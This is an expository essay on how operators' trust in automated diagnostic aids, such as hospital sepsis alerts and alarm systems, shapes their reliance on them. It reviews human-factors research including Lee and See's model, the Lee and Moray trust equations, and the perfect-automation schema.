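# How operators' trust in diagnostic aids shapes their reliance on automation

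## What diagnostic aids, trust and reliance are

A diagnostic aid is an automated system that reports the likely state of the world, such as whether a machine has a fault or a patient has a disease. A person, whom researchers call the operator, then decides whether to act on the report. Examples include smoke detectors, collision warnings in cars, icing alerts in cockpits and hospital software that flags patients who may be falling seriously ill. Since the 1980s, psychologists in human factors, the study of people at work with machines, have tried to explain what determines whether operators act on these reports, and their usual explanation has been trust.

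Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, had to decide whether to act on an alert that flagged one of her patients for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. She was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. She drew blood for a test anyway, although this could expose the patient to infection and add to his costs. The test came back negative. "I can't know why. I just have to do it," she said of such alerts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, a summary of a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report. Beebe understood the hospital's rules to require the blood draw unless a physician approved an override, and thought she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. The hospital, however, told the Journal that the protocol was a recommendation and that nurses who override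 an algorithm face no discipline unless they blatantly breach standards of care.

On either account, Beebe acted on an alert she did not believe. Much of the field's vocabulary exists to distinguish acting on an alert from believing it.

### Diagnosis, control and the data behind an alert

Automation can gather information, diagnose, select an action or carry one out. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), take this division from earlier work and classify alarms and decision-support systems as diagnostic. The user of a diagnostic aid makes a new decision at every message, whereas a pilot using an autopilot, which carries out actions, mainly decides whether to leave it on.

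An organisation can blur the distinction between diagnosis and action by tying a fixed response to an alert. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a case at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, where a sepsis flag appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse, following protocol, told another nurse, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and refused, reasoning that her kidneys could not clear the fluid and that it might end up in her lungs. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Hart's objection was to the treatment and would have applied even if the sepsis diagnosis was correct.

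Beebe's complaint that she could not know why applies to many of these systems. Spain and Bliss observe that operators rarely have access to the raw data an aid is diagnosing, and that even when they do, the data may be too hard to interpret. For example, a smoke detector may be several floors away, and a sepsis model reduces a whole medical record to a score. The computer scientist Suchi Saria told Scientific American that such tools should identify the signals behind an alert, since a score alone gives clinicians little to work with. In the same article, the health-policy researcher Ziad Obermeyer points out that the models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out how a patient answers questions or walks. Nurses and software therefore work from partly different evidence, which is a reason to have both but also makes their disagreements hard to settle on the spot.

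An operator with access to the underlying data can check an alarm against it instead of simply acting on the alarm or ignoring it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, call this cross-checking and note that it usually takes time the operator needs for other tasks.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

Trust, according to Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), is the attitude that an agent will help a person to achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another human being. Vulnerability means that the person stands to lose something if the agent fails; someone with nothing at stake has no need of trust. Reliance is a behaviour, the act of going along with the aid's output. (Some authors call it dependence.)

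Researchers define trust differently. Lee and See collect definitions of it as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the behaviour itself. The choice matters because if trust is reliance, the claim that trust causes reliance is circular. Under Lee and See's own definition, the claim can be false, since an operator may trust a system but not use it because they lack time or because engaging it isn't worth the effort.

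Beebe's case is the opposite, and it may not be unusual. In a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United, also reported by Becker's Hospital Review, 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against their patients' interests. Of those, 31% said they were not allowed to override the algorithm, and another 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The union has a position on the matter and is not a neutral pollster, but the answers show how a workplace rule can make nurses rely on an algorithm whatever their attitude toward it. Nobody can observe that attitude directly, so researchers mostly work with reported trust, which is the trust people state on a rating scale or questionnaire.

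Trust and reliance both differ from reliability, which is a property of the aid. Spain and Bliss showed that reliance can change while the aid's performance stays the same. They gave 41 students simulated radar images to search for a hidden target, showing each image for one second and then the aid's stated confidence that a target was there. The only difference between groups was that some students read that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete. When the images were poor and the aid was 75% confident, students with the "advanced" aid reported a target on about 20 of 24 trials, compared with 18 for students with the "obsolete" one. With clear images, the description made no reliable difference. Spain and Bliss call these responses "trust behaviors", a phrase that combines trust and behavior, which their introduction separates. They measured only responses, so it is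 an inference that the description worked by changing an attitude.

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the aid can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the aid's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Self-confidence, which was high in Beebe's case, is the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task without the aid, and it is separate from trust.

### Following and rejecting advice

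An aid's advice is right or wrong, and the operator follows it or does not. That makes four outcomes.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator follows it** | Correct decision | Error through reliance |
| **Operator rejects it** | Error through rejection | Correct decision, against the aid |

Over-reliance means following an aid when one should not, and under-use means rejecting or underweighting an aid that would have helped. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley used the older names "misuse" for over-reliance and "disuse" for under-use. They attributed disuse largely to false alarms, and the false alarms to designers who set alarm thresholds without considering how rare the danger was. They used "abuse" for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effect on the people who must work with it. If Beebe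 was right about her hospital's rules, the fault in her case may lie with those rules rather than with her judgement of the aid.

Whether an operator should rely on an aid depends on what they have reason to do at the time. Someone who follows a good aid for good reasons will still go wrong whenever the aid does, so the top right-hand cell of the table does not by itself show over-reliance. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, defines misuse and disuse against the rational choice, which is to rely on the aid when that maximises gains or minimises losses. Its experiment used a cruder measure, counting errors as misuse when the aid was wrong and as disuse when it was right. Participants saw about 200 slides of terrain for three-quarters of a second each, then an aid's verdict on whether a camouflaged soldier was present,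 and then answered for themselves. They erred on 27% of the slides that the aid got wrong and 13% of those it got right.

Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that participants were more prone to misuse. The figures support this only in part. Some of the 27% must be slides on which participants would have erred without the aid. A good aid also creates far more chances for disuse than for misuse. If an aid were right on 90 of 100 slides, these rates would produce about 12 errors against correct advice and 3 in line with wrong advice.

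Two more terms describe relying too much on automation. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Automation bias refers to the errors people make when they use an aid in place of their own checking, either by missing what the aid misses (an omission error) or by following its wrong advice (a commission error). Beebe didn't really make either kind of error, since she had checked the alert against what she knew of the patient and privately rejected it.

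### One aid, 1,000 cases

Suppose that an aid monitors 1,000 cases, of which 50 are faults. It catches 45 of the faults and raises 95 false alarms.

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| **Silence** | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The aid is right in 45 + 855 = 900 cases, so it is 90% accurate. An operator who hears an alarm, however, needs to know how often alarms are right, and one who hears nothing needs to know the same about silences. These shares are the aid's predictive values, which Manzey and colleagues define as follows:

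- Positive predictive value = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) = 45 ÷ 140 = 32%
- Negative predictive value = correct silences ÷ (correct silences + misses) = 855 ÷ 860 = 99.4%

About two in three of the aid's alarms are false, but its silences are almost always correct. Researchers therefore distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance on silence, which is acting as if all is well because the aid reports nothing. An operator could reasonably be wary of this aid's alarms and still trust its silences.

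The figure for alarms is low because faults are rare, not because the detector is bad. It catches 90% of faults and gives a false alarm in only 10% of sound cases, but there are 19 sound cases for every fault. If half of the 1,000 cases were faults, the same detector's alarms and silences would each be right 90% of the time. If only 10 were faults, its alarms would be right 8% of the time. Manzey and colleagues used this dependence in their experiments. By changing only how common critical events were, they raised the positive predictive value of one alarm system from 0.1 to 0.9, while its negative predictive value fell from 0.98 to 0.41. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied the same reasoning to cars. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with few false alarms per mile of safe driving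 will be wrong most of the times it sounds.

Sepsis software behaves similarly. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that use the second version of a widely sold model from the records company Epic. (It is not known whether Beebe's or Hart's alert came from this model.) At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of alarms were correct, depending on the health system. When the model raised no alarm, it was correct 97% to 99% of the time, largely because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8% of the encounters analysed involved sepsis, so a clinician who assumed that nobody had it would have been right 98.2% of the time without any software.

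Even for one model in one hospital, predictive value depends on whether one counts hospital stays or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) evaluated the same Epic model and found a positive predictive value of 14.5% per hospital stay but only about 4% per prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. Predictive value also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the model against three official definitions in 198,494 encounters. It best distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting. But that definition was also the narrowest, and at the threshold that best balanced detected cases against false alarms,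 only 6.8% of alarms were correct under it, compared with 11.4% under the definition common in research.

How far an operator should trust an aid therefore depends on whether it has raised an alarm or stayed silent, on the ward where it is used, and on which function is in use at that moment. Lee and See use the word "specificity" for trust that follows such differences. The pattern of errors may matter as well as their number. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, Sanchez criticizes research on reliability for concentrating on the error rate and almost ignoring how errors are spread over time.

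Predictive value also does not settle whether to act on an alarm, because a missed fault and a needless response are seldom equally harmful. With the aid in the example, acting on an alarm is better whenever missing a fault does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a needless response (95 ÷ 45). At the University of Michigan, where Wong and colleagues found 13% of alarms to be right, the ratio would have to exceed 6.7. The harm of missing a case of sepsis probably exceeds that of an unnecessary blood test by more than this ratio. Testing every flagged patient can therefore be sensible even though most of the alarms are false, and Beebe's negative result does not show that following the alert was a mistake. It could still have been a mistake if she had good enough evidence of her own about that particular patient, which the average for all flagged patients leaves out.

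### Where the explanations part

Researchers disagree about what determines an operator's response to an alert. The dominant view in human factors is that trust guides the choice, and that people rely on an aid too much or too little when their trust doesn't match its capability. A rival account holds that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so an aid's errors count heavily against it. Other researchers leave out attitudes and treat the aid's output as evidence that operators weigh along with their own. They describe performance by sensitivity, which is how well someone tells signal from noise, and criterion, which is how strong the evidence must be for someone to switch from "no" to "yes". *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tests one such model, in which people shift their criterion in the direction of the aid's diagnosis but not far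 enough. Researchers who study attention look at what operators check and how often. Some critics think "overtrust" and "complacency" only rename the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

Some of this can be tested. If trust drives reliance, the trust people report should predict who follows an aid, among doctors using diagnostic AI as well as students in a laboratory. Researchers should also be able to test whether false alarms and misses damage a single kind of trust or two separate kinds. The most practical question is whether people rely on an aid better after their trust in it has been corrected.

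## The view that trust guides reliance

The idea that trust explains what operators do with automation goes back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan. According to Lee and See, he suggested in 1975 that trust might mediate relationships between people and machines much as it does between people. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) developed this idea in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*. In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a computer, watches it run a process and steps in when necessary. They argued that this supervisor acts on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. A supervisor who distrusts a sound system will spend time checking its low-level functions and, past some point, will prefer to do the job by hand. They also had diagnosis in mind, since one question they imagined an operator asking was "Can I trust those warning indicators?"

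Sheridan and Hennessy offered almost no data. They expected novices to distrust a new system, but they cited a finding that fairly inexperienced operators sometimes handed a task to a computer despite readily available evidence that the operators could do it better and faster themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that the field needed a theory of trust.

### A theory borrowed from human relationships

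Bonnie Muir developed an account of trust in machines by combining two accounts of trust between people. In 1983, Barber had described trust as three expectations: that the natural and social order will persist, that people will perform their roles competently, and that they will put others' interests before their own when duty requires it. In 1985, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had proposed that trust in a partner grows in stages, based first on the partner's predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith. Muir crossed Barber's expectations with these stages. In *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, Raeth and Reising (1998) explain that in a cockpit, the three expectations mean that automation should behave the same way every time, perform its tasks correctly, and actually carry out the tasks it is responsible for.

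The expectation of duty is the hardest to transfer from people to machines, because a colleague may neglect a duty out of laziness or disloyalty, while a pump has no motives. Lee and See answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and that people may credit it with motives anyway, especially if it talks.

In *The dynamics of trust* (2000), Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan compared trust in automation with trust in people. Participants ran a simulated plant and could hand control of a pump to either an automatic controller or a supposed human operator, which was really the same controller. Trust correlated with the decision to hand over control in both conditions, and more strongly when participants knew their partner was a machine. Only when they believed their partner was human did participants also consider how they themselves appeared, delegating more if they thought they seemed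 untrustworthy. Trust in automation may therefore predict behaviour better than trust in people does, because fewer social considerations affect the decision.

### The pasteurisation experiments

Most of the early evidence comes from a simulated plant that pasteurises milk. Participants can leave parts of the plant, such as a pump, to automatic controllers or run them by hand. The experimenters introduce faults, and the participants rate their trust throughout the experiment.

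Muir and Moray (1996) report two such experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. Trust and use had a high positive correlation. Operators left trusted automation running and took over from automation they distrusted. They also monitored automation less when they trusted it more. Their trust rested mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components.

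The experiments gave less support to Muir's stages of trust. Faith mattered early and predictability late, the reverse of the order in human relationships. Lee and See explain that the operators began with a written description of what the automation was for and had no record of its performance. Jieun Lee (2020) repeated the tasks with 12 male students in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Neither order appeared, and dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. In an atlas of replications, FORRT lists the published version of Jieun Lee's work as a failed replication of *Trust in automation. Part II*. The failure concerns what trust is based on and how it develops, and does not settle whether trust is associated with use.

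John Lee and Neville Moray used the plant to follow trust over time. In 1992 they published an equation for it, which Raeth and Reising reproduce:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T(t) is the operator's trust at time t, on a scale from 1 to 10, and each time step is six minutes. F(t) is the size of the fault. It is 0 when there is no fault and 1, 2, 3 or 4 when the controls miss the operator's setting by an average of 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%, respectively. P(t) is performance as a percentage of the best possible. Adding terms from more than one step back did not improve the fit.

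If the largest fault lasts for one step and performance does not change, trust falls at once by 0.740 × 4, or about 3 points. One step later it is still 0.5 points below its old level, and a step after that it is 0.3 points below. If the fault persists instead, trust keeps falling and levels off about 4.1 points below its old level. In practice a fault usually harms performance too, and each 10-point drop in performance lowers trust by another 0.6 points in the same step.

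Because the model has separate terms for faults and performance, a fault lowers trust by more than the resulting loss of performance alone would. Muir and Moray likewise found that signs of incompetence lowered trust even when they did no harm. The performance terms also allow trust to recover while a fault continues. According to Lee and See, trust declined under lasting faults until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

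### Trust minus self-confidence

An operator who distrusts a controller may still leave it on if they think they would do even worse by hand. Lee and Moray's second equation, from 1994, therefore compares trust with self-confidence. Raeth and Reising give its form, which in simpler notation is:

A(t) = φ A(t−1) + a [T(t) − S(t)] + b B + random variation

A is the share of the work that the operator leaves to the automation, T is trust, S is self-confidence, and B is a stable bias for or against automation that differs from person to person. The weights φ, a and b are estimated from the data. The first term represents inertia, since people tend to stay with the mode they are already using. The second term increases the use of automation when trust exceeds self-confidence and reduces it when trust is lower.

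According to the equation, people generally use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, but inertia or a strong bias can keep them in manual control even after trust exceeds self-confidence. The equation also gives trust and self-confidence equal weight. Raeth and Reising, who adapted it for fighter pilots, doubted that the two always count equally and suggested weighting them separately.

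*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a doctoral dissertation (Lee, 1992), reports that trust and self-confidence, together with individual biases, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. These figures are for the whole model, and inertia and bias may account for much of them. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results. It also showed that the biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation, so the bias term does more than absorb variance that the rest of the model leaves unexplained.

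Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and See describe an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people were more confident in their own ability than in an automated system, although the system's performance was based on their own behaviour and was exactly as good. According to the 1994 equation, such people will use the system too little even if their trust in it is perfectly calibrated. Correcting their reliance would then require changing their self-confidence.

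Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested in three experiments how the gap between trust and self-confidence relates to automation use. Earlier work had suggested, surprisingly, that task difficulty did not affect whether people chose to use automation. In Patton's first experiment, participants managed a warehouse under lower or higher workload while also doing a second task. They used the automation more when their trust was higher and their self-confidence lower. The higher workload did not affect use, but it did not change self-confidence either, so the gap gave no reason to expect an effect.

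In Patton's second experiment, participants detected hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. Their use of automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels, which suggests that difficulty matters if the contrast is large enough. Use was again related to the gap between trust and self-confidence, but Patton measured trust and self-confidence only at the end, so the experiment could not show whether the gap changed with difficulty. The third experiment used the same task to compare actual and perceived difficulty. Perceived workload and changes in the gap both influenced use. The gap was thus still related to use in new tasks three decades after Lee and Moray, though workload seems to matter too.

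None of this proves that trust comes before reliance. The equation relates use to trust at the same moment, and a fault that lowers trust may also give the operator a good reason to take over, regardless of how they feel about the machine. Reliance may also affect trust. According to Patton, Sheridan argued in 1989 that depending on automation raises trust in it, because people want to trust what they depend on. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, still lists dependence on the automation as one of seven attributes of trust and trustworthiness. If dependence is part of trust, we should expect the two to go together.

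### From controllers to diagnostic aids

The pasteurisation experiments tested automatic controllers. Participants decided whether a machine or a person should run a pump, whereas users of a diagnostic aid decide whether to believe its report. Patton's ship-detection task is more like using a diagnostic aid, but it measured how often people chose to use automation rather than whether they accepted a verdict they had already seen.

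Lee and See cite some evidence about advice and warnings. In a study of a navigation aid for drivers, errors reduced trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where drivers were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one, as we would expect if reliance depends on the gap between trust and self-confidence. In another experiment, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that exaggerated the alarms' accuracy counteracted the delay, even though the alarms themselves had not changed.

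### Lee and See's model

Lee and See built their model to explain two opposite failures, both of which they attribute partly to poorly calibrated trust. In one, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In the other, some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

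The model has four steps, which Lee and See took from a general theory of behaviour by Ajzen and Fishbein. An operator forms beliefs about the automation from experience, displays and what colleagues say. These beliefs shape an attitude, which is trust. Trust then combines with self-confidence, workload, perceived risk and the effort of using the automation to produce an intention to rely on it. The intention leads to reliance unless something prevents it, such as a lack of time or a mistake in setting up the system. In this model, a workplace rule, such as the one that Beebe, the oncology nurse, thought she had to follow, affects the steps after trust and does not change trust itself.

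The beliefs that support trust concern three things:

- **Performance** is what the automation does, including how reliably it has done it so far.
- **Process** is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

Beebe objected that the sepsis alert overlooked her patient's leukaemia. Her objection concerned process, so a good record with other patients would not have answered it. Lee and See argue that trust is more robust when it rests on several grounds than on one, and that conflict between the grounds weakens it. They also use the three grounds, performance, process and purpose, to correct Muir's theory. If these are kinds of evidence rather than stages, trust can begin with whichever kind the operator has.

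Evidence affects trust by three routes. On the analytic route, the operator reasons about the evidence, for example by estimating how often an alarm is right. On the analogical route, which is quicker, the operator categorizes the aid or relies on a rule or the aid's reputation, as people did with the gossip about false alarms. On the affective route, trust depends on the operator's feelings. Lee and See consider this route the most important and hold that feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse.

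Their support for this comes largely from research outside automation. In a gambling task, healthy people showed a bodily stress response before risky choices and began to avoid them before they consciously recognised the risk. Patients with prefrontal damage that had impaired their emotions but not their reasoning played much worse. The result makes it plausible that feelings steer decisions under risk, but a gambling task cannot establish whether they steer a nurse's response to an alert. If trust worked only by the analytic route, it would also be hard to distinguish from an estimate of the aid's accuracy, and the word "trust" would add little.

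#### How trust can fail to match the aid

Besides calibration, the model also includes resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. Trust has poor resolution if, for example, someone rates it 6 for an aid that is right 60% of the time and 7 for one that is right 95% of the time.

Specificity has two forms. With high functional specificity, trust attaches to particular functions or modes and not to the system as a whole. Muir and Moray found this kind of specificity between components of their plant but not within them. With high temporal specificity, trust changes from moment to moment as capability changes. In Lee and Moray's first equation, the 0.570 carried over from one step to the next limits temporal specificity, because an operator is still partly responding to how the plant behaved six minutes earlier.

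#### The feedback loop

Reliance also affects trust. An operator who distrusts a controller switches it off and then has little chance to see that it has improved, while one who trusts it leaves it on, usually sees it work, and comes to trust it more. Lee and See argue that two people who begin with slightly different levels of trust can end up far apart, one using automatic control all the time and the other never. They suggest that this feedback loop may explain why Lee and Moray found that trust did not fully recover after the automation became more reliable. It may also explain why, when an aid begins unreliable and later improves, trust and reliance stay lower than its new performance warrants.

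The loop works differently for a diagnostic aid because an operator can observe its reports without relying on them, as Lee and See point out about automation that marks possible targets. A nurse who has stopped believing an alarm still hears it, and can learn that it was right if the patient gets worse. But she may never find out if nobody orders the test, or if she treats the patient for some other reason. Distrust of a diagnostic aid should be easier to repair than distrust of an automated controller if operators learn what happened in the cases they dismissed.

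### Where trust comes from

Later researchers have paid more attention to differences between people and settings. Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review, which according to Sheridan covered 101 papers and 127 studies, divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload or risk. Learned trust comes from a person's knowledge and experience of a system, including its reliability. Only learned trust depends on the particular aid, so two operators with the same experience of the same aid may still trust it to different degrees.

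However, a trusting disposition does not affect reliance in a simple way. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. If a trusting disposition simply made people rely on automation carelessly, the high scorers should have detected fewer failures. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine, but they offer this as a possibility for others to test.

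### What the view predicts

If trust guides reliance, a change in trust should change reliance even when the aid stays the same. The gossip experiment fits this prediction, and so does Spain and Bliss's experiment with the "advanced" and "obsolete" aids. However, both manipulations could have affected reliance directly through beliefs about the aid's accuracy.

The model also predicts that people who report more trust in an aid will generally rely on it more, and that the gap between trust and self-confidence will predict reliance better than trust alone. Operators with different histories should treat the same aid differently. Errors should reduce reliance by reducing trust, even if the first errors count for more than later ones. Training or displays that improve the calibration of trust should reduce both over-reliance and under-use, which would be the view's main practical benefit.

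Lee and See write, "Trust guides, but does not completely determine, reliance." Parasuraman and Riley had already named workload and risk alongside trust as influences on the use of automation, and warned that this use is hard to predict because such factors interact and people differ greatly.

This caution is reasonable, but it makes the view hard to refute. When someone trusts an aid and ignores it, or distrusts it and follows it, a defender can attribute the behavior to workload, self-confidence or a hospital rule. That explanation is convincing only if researchers measured those factors or held them constant. Lee and Moray's second equation is easier to refute than the general model because it specifies which quantities matter and how they combine. A study that raised trust without changing self-confidence, workload or the aid itself, and found no change in reliance, would be evidence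 against both.

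## The view that people hold machines to a standard of near perfection

In Lee and Moray's first equation, a fault lowers trust by more than the lost performance alone would. The equation gives the size of the drop but does not explain it. One possible reason is that people expect machines not to make mistakes. Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) develop this idea in *Similarities and Differences between Human–Human and Human–Automation Trust*, which compares operators' trust in automated aids with their trust in human team-mates. They accept that people apply norms from human relationships to "intelligent machines". But they argue that people know a colleague will sometimes slip, and may blame tiredness or bad luck, whereas they expect a machine to perform almost perfectly. A machine's error therefore stands out, and the operator remembers it and loses more trust than they would in a colleague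 who had made the same mistake.

Dzindolet's group, who ran the soldier-detection experiments, named this expectation the perfect-automation schema in 2002. A schema is a ready-made idea of what a kind of thing is like. Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, explains how the schema could lead to under-use. Errors contradict the schema, so operators readily remember them, come to think the aid less reliable than it is, and stop using it. If so, the same person would overestimate an aid's reliability at first and underestimate it later.

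### Ordinary social rules

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford argued that people apply ordinary social rules to computers. In one of their experiments, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as they might be more polite to someone's face. In another, people who believed they were on a team with a computer were more open to its suggestions than people who believed they were working separately. Nass thought the participants followed these rules out of unthinking habit, not because they took computers for people.

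This view and the perfect-automation schema describe much of operators' behavior in the same way, but they differ on how operators respond when a person and a machine give the same advice.

| | If people treat the aid like a colleague | If people expect machines to be nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| **Before any advice** | The same description earns the same expectations | People expect fewer errors from the machine |
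| **After the same errors** | Person and machine lose equally | The machine loses more |
| **After errors by an "expert"** | The label affects person and machine alike | The label does more harm to the machine |

The first difference is the least decisive. People expect more accurate sums from an accountant than from a stranger, and a follower of Nass could say that they expect more of a computer because they see it as a specialist too. That doesn't explain as easily why a machine should lose more trust than a person with the same record. The results of *The dynamics of trust* fit both views, since trust was associated with delegation for both kinds of partner, but more strongly for the machine.

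### Expectations and errors in the soldier-detection studies

Dzindolet and colleagues measured expectations before participants had seen any advice. They told some students that a computer routine would help them to find a camouflaged soldier in 200 slides, and others that they would see the answers of a previous participant. Both groups knew that their aid was imperfect. On average, students expected about 14 errors from the computer and 46 from the person, which means that they expected the computer to be right 93% of the time and the person 77%. Dzindolet and colleagues call this a "bias toward automation". (This is not the same as automation bias.)

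An aid that is right on 90% of the slides makes 20 errors. These students expected fewer errors than that from a computer and more than twice as many from a person. If people judge an aid against their expectations, the same record should disappoint them when the aid is a computer and impress them when it is a person.

In related experiments, students gave their own answer to each slide before they saw the aid's. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides. Even among students who had learned that the aid did far better than they did, 81% chose their own answers. This looks like severe under-use of a good machine, the opposite of what the group found when the aid answered first and students erred more often on the slides it got wrong. The two results are hard to compare,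 however, because one comes from answers to individual slides and the other from a single choice about payment.

The students' reasons make it doubtful that disappointment with the machine was the main cause. In one experiment, only 23% of those who rejected the aid wrote that they trusted it less than themselves. Others thought they should be paid for their own work. One wrote that "anything earned should be based on how well I did or didn't do." About 44% of students with a human aid gave a moral reason of this kind, compared with 17% of those with a computer. This difference is also a problem for Nass's view, since it suggests that students felt less bound by a social rule about credit when their partner was a machine.

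People may also reject a good aid because they overrate their own performance. Dzindolet and colleagues hold that people tend to do this, and that they compare the aid's perceived reliability with their own, much as Lee and Moray compare trust with self-confidence. In a later experiment, showing students how much better the aid had done reduced under-use, whether the feedback came after every slide or at the end. Feedback after every slide also showed them each of the aid's errors, which might have made under-use worse if visible errors were the main problem, but it showed them their own more numerous errors too.

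The group's *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003) reports three studies of trust using the same task. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance. This fits the schema, because an error that people expect does not contradict their beliefs about the machine. However, the explanation also raised trust when the aid did not deserve it, which is a reason for caution about explanations as a remedy in AI tools. Students seem to have used the explanation to excuse errors in general rather than to tell good advice from bad.

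### Following a change in reliability

If a few errors were enough to destroy trust, people would hardly distinguish between a fairly good aid and a poor one. In *Automated Diagnostic Aids* (2001), Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang tested how well people make such distinctions. Participants had to decide whether reported system failures were genuine, using only an automated aid's diagnosis. One group began with an aid that was 60% accurate, another with one that was 80% accurate, and a third with a perfect one. Halfway through, the first aid improved to 80% and the perfect one dropped to 80%, while the middle one stayed the same. All three groups therefore had equally accurate aids in the second half, but had seen different accuracy in the first.

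Participants noticed both the initial differences in the aid's reliability and the later changes. So they saw the aid as more or less reliable, and their view of it could improve as well as worsen. But their estimates of its reliability and their stated confidence did not match how often they agreed with it. Wiegmann and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure trust and reliance separately.

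Even a perfect match between agreement and reliability would not have been ideal. Someone with no other evidence who agrees with an 80% reliable aid on a random 80% of cases will be right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but would be right 80% of the time by always agreeing. Bartlett and McCarley point out in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* that operators who do have evidence of their own also tend to gain less from an aid than they would by combining the two in a statistically ideal way.

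### Errors that look easy

Which errors an aid makes may matter more than how many it makes. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (2006), in which participants searched for targets with the help of an aid. In the first of two experiments, one group's aid missed targets that were easy to see, and the other group's aid missed targets that were difficult to see. In the second, the aid made errors only on difficult trials for some participants and on both difficult and easy trials for others. The errors on easy trials were misses for some participants and false alarms for others.

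In both experiments, participants who had seen easy errors trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials. They also lowered their criterion for reporting a target and performed worse overall. Easy misses and easy false alarms had similar effects. Participants were rejecting advice on the trials where they most needed it because the aid had made mistakes on trials where they needed no help.

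A person who misses a large, clear target will probably miss a small, blurred one too. But a detector may use features that people do not, so it may miss targets that people find easy and still find harder ones. Errors on easy targets therefore harm trust partly because operators judge a machine by human standards of difficulty, which is closer to Nass's view than to the idea of a separate standard for machines. These errors are also easier to notice, because without feedback, an operator who cannot see a target cannot know that the aid missed it.

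Spain uses this second point to reinterpret an experiment by Maltz and Shinar in which an imperfect aid helped participants detect difficult targets but made them worse at detecting easy ones. Maltz and Shinar attributed the harm to extra workload. Spain suggests instead that participants saw the aid's errors, lost trust in it and ignored it. Maltz and Shinar did not measure trust, so their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

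### The same aid as "expert" or "novice"

An experimenter can change what people expect of an aid by changing only its description. In an early experiment by Dijkstra, participants decided three legal cases using an attorney's notes, which always pointed to the correct sentence, and a computer described as an expert system, which was always wrong. Participants relied too much on the computer, and those who did reported less mental effort. As Spain observes, Dijkstra had no condition with a less impressive description, so nobody can tell how much the word "expert" contributed.

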